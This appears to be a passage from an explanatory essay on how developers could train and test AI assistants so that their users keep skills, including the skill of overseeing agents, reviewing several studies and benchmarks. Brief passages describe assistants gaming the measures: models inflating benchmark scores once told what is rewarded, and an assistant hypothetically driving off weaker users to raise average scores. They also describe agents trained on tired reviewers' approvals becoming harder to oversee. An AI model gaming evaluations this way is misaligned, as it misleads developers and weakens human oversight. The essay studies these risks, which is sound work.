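| Such output weakens people's judgement | People do worse alone after short sessions with full answers, but there is no long-term test of overseers |

A developer could test the loop by training one copy of an agent on approvals from the first hour of people's shifts and another on approvals from the last hour, then planting the same errors in both copies' plans. If rested reviewers missed more errors in the second copy's plans, training on tired people's approvals would have made the agent harder to oversee.

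Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers are moving from human feedback to AI feedback, which they argue makes human feedback less reliable as a corrective. That is fair, but the move should also weaken the loop, since a tired person's approval can't distort training that doesn't use it.

They would accept training on people's preferences if developers checked the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. For example, a developer could plant errors and ignore approvals from people who miss them. This would make the training data more reliable without improving anyone's skill.

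### An objective with two terms

To reward skill itself, a developer could score an assistant like this:

value = result now + w × later unaided performance

The first term is performance with the assistant, and w is the weight on the same people's later performance without it. For the two invented tools from earlier, tool A scores 0.92 + 0.70w and tool B scores 0.89 + 0.80w, so B scores higher when w is above 0.3.

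The weight w is hard to choose. If a tool works 99% of the time, outages alone would justify a weight of only about 0.01, since people work without the tool in one case out of 100. This is why outages couldn't justify choosing B earlier. A weight of 0.3 would need another justification, such as a duty to train newcomers or a fear that the AI will get worse without anyone noticing.

The later test also has to match the reason. If the aim is oversight, it should be a seeded test on finished AI work.

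Teaching users can be worthwhile even for a developer who cares only about decisions made with the tool. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which an algorithm chooses which tests a doctor should order. The doctor interprets the results, sometimes with mistaken beliefs about how much each test matters, but learns a test's true importance by using it.

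In their example, the true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If the algorithm requests all three, the doctor's expected squared error is 0.2525, mostly because the doctor overweights test 1. If it leaves out test 1, the error is 0.0925. If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, requesting all three tests reduces the error to zero from the second patient on. Without test 1, the error falls only to 0.09, because the doctor never learns to use the most informative test. The total error for two patients is lower without test 1 (0.1825 against 0.2525), but for three patients it is lower with all three tests (0.2525 against 0.2725).

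Noti and colleagues give the algorithm a level of patience, δ, which works much like w. Each patient counts δ times as much as the one before. With an unlimited number of patients, using all three tests is better when 0.09δ/(1 − δ) is more than 0.16, which means δ must be above 0.64. They prove that a more patient algorithm chooses more informative tests, and that a patient enough algorithm always chooses the most informative set.

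These are proofs rather than experiments with people. The main results assume that the algorithm has access to the doctor's beliefs and that the doctor eventually learns the truth. Teaching the doctor also makes the expected error for the first patient almost three times as large, so a hospital should let the doctor learn on old cases if it can.

### One late score for thousands of replies

In practice, a developer would have to wait for the later test, pay people to take it, and work out which of the assistant's replies had affected the scores. Suppose a clinical officer sees 30 patients a day for three months and then takes the test. Their single score would reflect about 2,000 visits, as well as everything they learned from colleagues.

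In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) devised a way to assign credit in a short experiment. Participants again chose exercises for a fictional person, and each question depended on one concept, such as safety or intensity. During a block of questions, a participant always got the same kind of help with a given concept: a recommendation with a reason, a reason alone, help on request or no help. If the participant later answered a question about that concept correctly without AI, the researchers credited each earlier use of that kind of help with the concept.

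They used records from 142 people to work out which help to give in which situation. Their reward has the same two terms as the formula above:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the current answer is right, d is 1 if the later unaided answer is right, and λ is the weight on learning. The method produced one set of rules for accuracy, with λ at 0, and another for learning, with λ at 1. It used separate rules for people who do and don't enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

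The researchers then tried the rules on new people, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another, and tested them without AI straight afterwards. In both experiments, people made better decisions with the accuracy rules than when the AI always gave a recommendation and a reason. In the first, people with a high need for cognition got 75% right, slightly more than the AI's 71%. But the rules depended on whether the AI was right on each question, which a real system couldn't know. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

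The learning rules had much less effect. They led to better unaided scores than the accuracy rules in only one of four comparisons, among people with a low need for cognition in the first experiment, and the larger experiment did not replicate this result. The learning rules also did not clearly beat constant recommendations in the first experiment. Buçinca and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that the rules would do at least as well, but for people with a low need for cognition, the interval runs from 0.34 standard deviations worse to 0.48 better, which is too wide to show that the rules were as good.

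They blame a weak signal and the lack of any kind of help that reliably teaches. Both explanations are plausible. In the original 142 records, each person answered only one question per concept on each test, and someone who guessed would be right half the time. Longer tests would strengthen the signal. But training can only select among the kinds of help available, so if none of them teaches much, even a perfect reward won't produce a good teacher.

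### Training on simulated students

Real learners also produce data slowly. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical learner in a large collection of English essays wrote only three, and that collecting enough data on each user usually takes months or years. Many researchers therefore train tutors on simulated students, which can take thousands of tests a day.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, reward an AI maths tutor for something close to later unaided performance. The student is a small language model. After a conversation about one problem, it tries a new problem of the same type, with the tutor's messages hidden and only its own still visible. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

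gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A tutor trained on this reward alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, even though the answer to one problem is no use on the next. So Macina and colleagues added a rule that gives the tutor a penalty instead of a reward if it hands over the solution or says something false. The rule reduced the figure to 31%, but the simulated student's gain was almost the same (0.25 with the rule and 0.23 without it).

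The simulated student learned about equally well whether it worked out an answer or copied one. Real people may not, so this kind of student could lack the weakness the objective is meant to protect against. It also can't lose a skill over several months, because its underlying model never changes. Such a student might help researchers study how people learn something new, but it can't show whether an assistant causes deskilling.

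The short time horizon had another drawback. The trained tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before (21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%), which is probably good, but it stopped setting independent work. Each conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor got no reward for work whose benefits would appear over several problems. A developer who tests human users a few minutes after they lose access to the AI could make the same mistake.

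Better simulations may help. Yang and colleagues trained models to imitate individual students, using each student's records. In chess, their models predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when told to imitate the player. The models also switched to the correct answer after advice 91% of the time, but this is weak evidence of realism. The researchers compared the answer with the one the tutor wanted, not with what the player would really have done, so a simulated student who always took good advice would score 100%.

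They then used a simulated student to train a chess tutor. Experts rated the tutor as more accurate and more personal than two alternatives, but nobody tested whether its pupils became better at chess.

### Leaving the decisions to the user

Another approach is to train an assistant to leave people in control, in the hope that they will keep the skills they use. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) does this for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The paper defines empowerment as the influence a person's actions have on what happens next. Routine code is predictable, so writing it gives the programmer little influence. The assistant should write those parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

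To find the stopping point, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of an existing program is. The researchers train the assistant on the longest continuation that is still likely enough:

−log(probability of the continuation) < η

A higher threshold η lets the assistant write more before it stops. The method needs no ratings from users, so it avoids rewarding the assistant for approval that users give because they are tired.

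In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an ordinary one that also wrote short suggestions. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person versus 333), and people accepted a slightly higher share of them (8.1% versus 6.2%). They also deleted less of what they had accepted. But participants worked unassisted only before using the assistants, not afterwards, so the study can't show any effect on skill.

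An assistant could empower its users without helping them keep or build skill. One that writes all the routine code frees an expert to make design decisions, and might preserve the expert's skill. But it might prevent a beginner from acquiring that skill, because a beginner may need to write routine code to learn what it does.

Of these attempts, only the one by Buçinca and colleagues tested people after the help had ended.

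| Work | What the method rewards | Who took part | Tested people without AI afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Accuracy now, later unaided accuracy or both | 316 and 964 people | Yes, within minutes |
| Noti and colleagues | Accuracy over time as a doctor learns | Nobody (a mathematical model) | No |
| Macina and colleagues | A simulated student's score on a new problem | Simulated students | No |
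| Yang and colleagues | A simulated student's response to advice | Expert raters | No |
| Ellis and colleagues | Leaving decisions to the programmer | 18 programmers | No |

### Scoring replies or testing users

A developer could test for retained skill without training the assistant to promote it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations of decision support to cover the development of human skill as well as accuracy. Existing evaluations either score what a model writes or test the people who use it.

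*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models support people's ability to shape their own lives. One of its six parts, "Encourage Learning", uses 500 invented messages in which a user asks for guidance on a problem rather than the answer. Another AI model scores each reply, starting from ten points and deducting points for faults, including seven for giving the answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

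The average score across 25 models was only 33.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 62.0%, and GPT-5 got 42.9%. Models typically explained the problem step by step and then gave the answer anyway. These models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The test also covers only users who ask not to be given the answer, whereas a busy doctor or programmer usually asks for it.

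A reply can get full marks on the benchmark without teaching anyone anything. In the debugging study described earlier, students did somewhat better with direct help than with Socratic questions, but the questions would score higher on the benchmark. Two AI judges' scores also agreed much less on learning (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether a model left important decisions to the user (0.93).

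Scoring replies is still useful because it is quick and inexpensive. It can show that an update has made a model much more likely to hand over answers, so that a developer can investigate. But developers have to test users to find out how the update affected their skill.

AI developers have begun to run such tests, mostly in schools and universities. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the LearnLM trial described earlier, which had 165 students. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Their teachers were asked to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The feature improved maths results by 0.258 standard deviations, counting every student assigned to it, including the 31% who never used it. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval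 from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be small or large.

OpenAI's results are more mixed. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Students who used ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary online resources, but there was no such gain in neuroscience.

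OpenAI argues that test scores are too narrow to show how AI affects learning over time. Its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes new measures, developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford, that are being checked in a further randomised trial. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company that has "to invent a new measure" to show that its product works. That scepticism is reasonable, but so is OpenAI's point that a single exam can miss slow changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), the company eventually plans to release the measures to schools and universities, which would let outsiders check them. The measures should include a delayed test taken without AI, because its results would be harder for a developer to dismiss.

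These trials measure progress in a school subject, not whether a professional who uses an assistant for a year can still find its mistakes. According to *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, OpenAI expects some of its questions about learning to take years to answer and plans to run shorter studies alongside longer ones. Models may change several times before the long studies finish, so developers will need to find out which short-term results predict the long-term ones.

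### What developers say about dependence

Developers mostly treat dependence as a problem for students. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* presents a setting that guides people step by step instead of giving quick answers. The setting helps people who want to learn and remember to turn it on. OpenAI says it plans to train this behaviour into its main models once it knows what works. That could reach many more people, but someone would have to decide how much step-by-step guidance to give a doctor in a hurry.

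For people at work, the guidance puts most of the responsibility on the user. Mitchell and colleagues note that chatbot companies warn of mistakes and tell people to check important information. Such warnings don't help users who no longer know how to check. Mitchell and colleagues also say that Anthropic's framework for agents emphasises user control, while the frameworks from Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business describe the roles of human overseers but not what happens to people's attention over a long session.

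### Could developers game the measure?

An assistant trained to improve a score may raise it without improving users' skill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Scores that rate an assistant's replies are especially easy to raise. Macina and colleagues tested three leading models from Google and Anthropic as tutors and found that their scores for rigour ranged from 0.31 to 0.48. When the prompt described what the benchmark rewarded, the scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92. The models may have taught better, but the higher scores aren't enough to confirm it. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their own scores shouldn't be used as training targets.

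Tests of users are harder to game, but an assistant could still do it by drilling people on the kinds of case that come up in the test. It could also frustrate weaker users until they leave, which would raise the average score.

The best protection is a final test that is separate from training, designed by people independent of the developer, and scored for everyone who started with the assistant. A developer could also use later skill only to decide whether to release an assistant. This would put much less pressure on the measure but give the developer less guidance on how to improve a tool that failed.

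### Would it withhold help that people want?

A clinician treating a sick child needs the assistant to give the right dose rather than ask a question. Experts may also resent software that decides what is good for them. Someone who will never need a skill again is entitled to let the AI do the work.

This is a good argument against using the same weight everywhere. Noti and colleagues suggest relying on what people already know in an emergency and teaching when there is more time. An assistant could also keep answers available but make people ask for them. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people got complete solutions only on request. Fewer than 40% of those with the AI alone ever asked for one, and access to the AI did not detectably reduce later unaided performance. Feedback on people's own thinking reduced requests for answers and improved their later scores.

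People don't always dislike help that teaches them. In the first experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants with a low need for cognition who learned more also tended to enjoy the task more. The programmers in the empowerment study preferred the assistant that made fewer suggestions, though perhaps only because they disliked bad suggestions.

### Would it mean surveillance at work?

An assistant that adapts to its users' skill has to keep a record of it. The one in the exercise experiments tracked how often a person had been right about each concept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the AI and whether they catch planted errors. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Workers who expect this might learn to look careful, for example by leaving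 a plan open for an extra minute.

Much of the research doesn't need records of individual users' skill. A developer can pay volunteers to take part in trials and use the results to improve the assistant for everyone. An employer can pool results from many staff and lose little information, since individual scores are imprecise anyway. A personalised assistant is harder to justify because it does need a record of its user's skill. It could keep that record where only the user can see it, but people would have to trust the employer and the developer to keep it private.

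### Developer or employer?

Only developers can change how a model behaves, but they would have to learn from employers which skills staff need. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses and other support for careful checking, and employers to provide breaks, training and regular practice without AI. They argue that neither set of measures is enough alone.

Developers and employers both have weak incentives to preserve users' skill. A developer earns more from an assistant that people use for everything, and an employer has little reason to pay for skills that staff will take to their next job. If each waits for the other to act, users have to protect their own skill while using a tool that makes this difficult.

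Developers and hospitals could sensibly divide the testing according to what each can measure. A developer has the money and the range of users to run trials before release, and could publish how well people perform without the assistant after using it. A hospital can't repeat those trials for every update, but it can choose which skills it needs, decide how much weight to give them, and test its own staff. It could also refuse to buy an assistant without published trial results, which would give developers a commercial reason to produce them.
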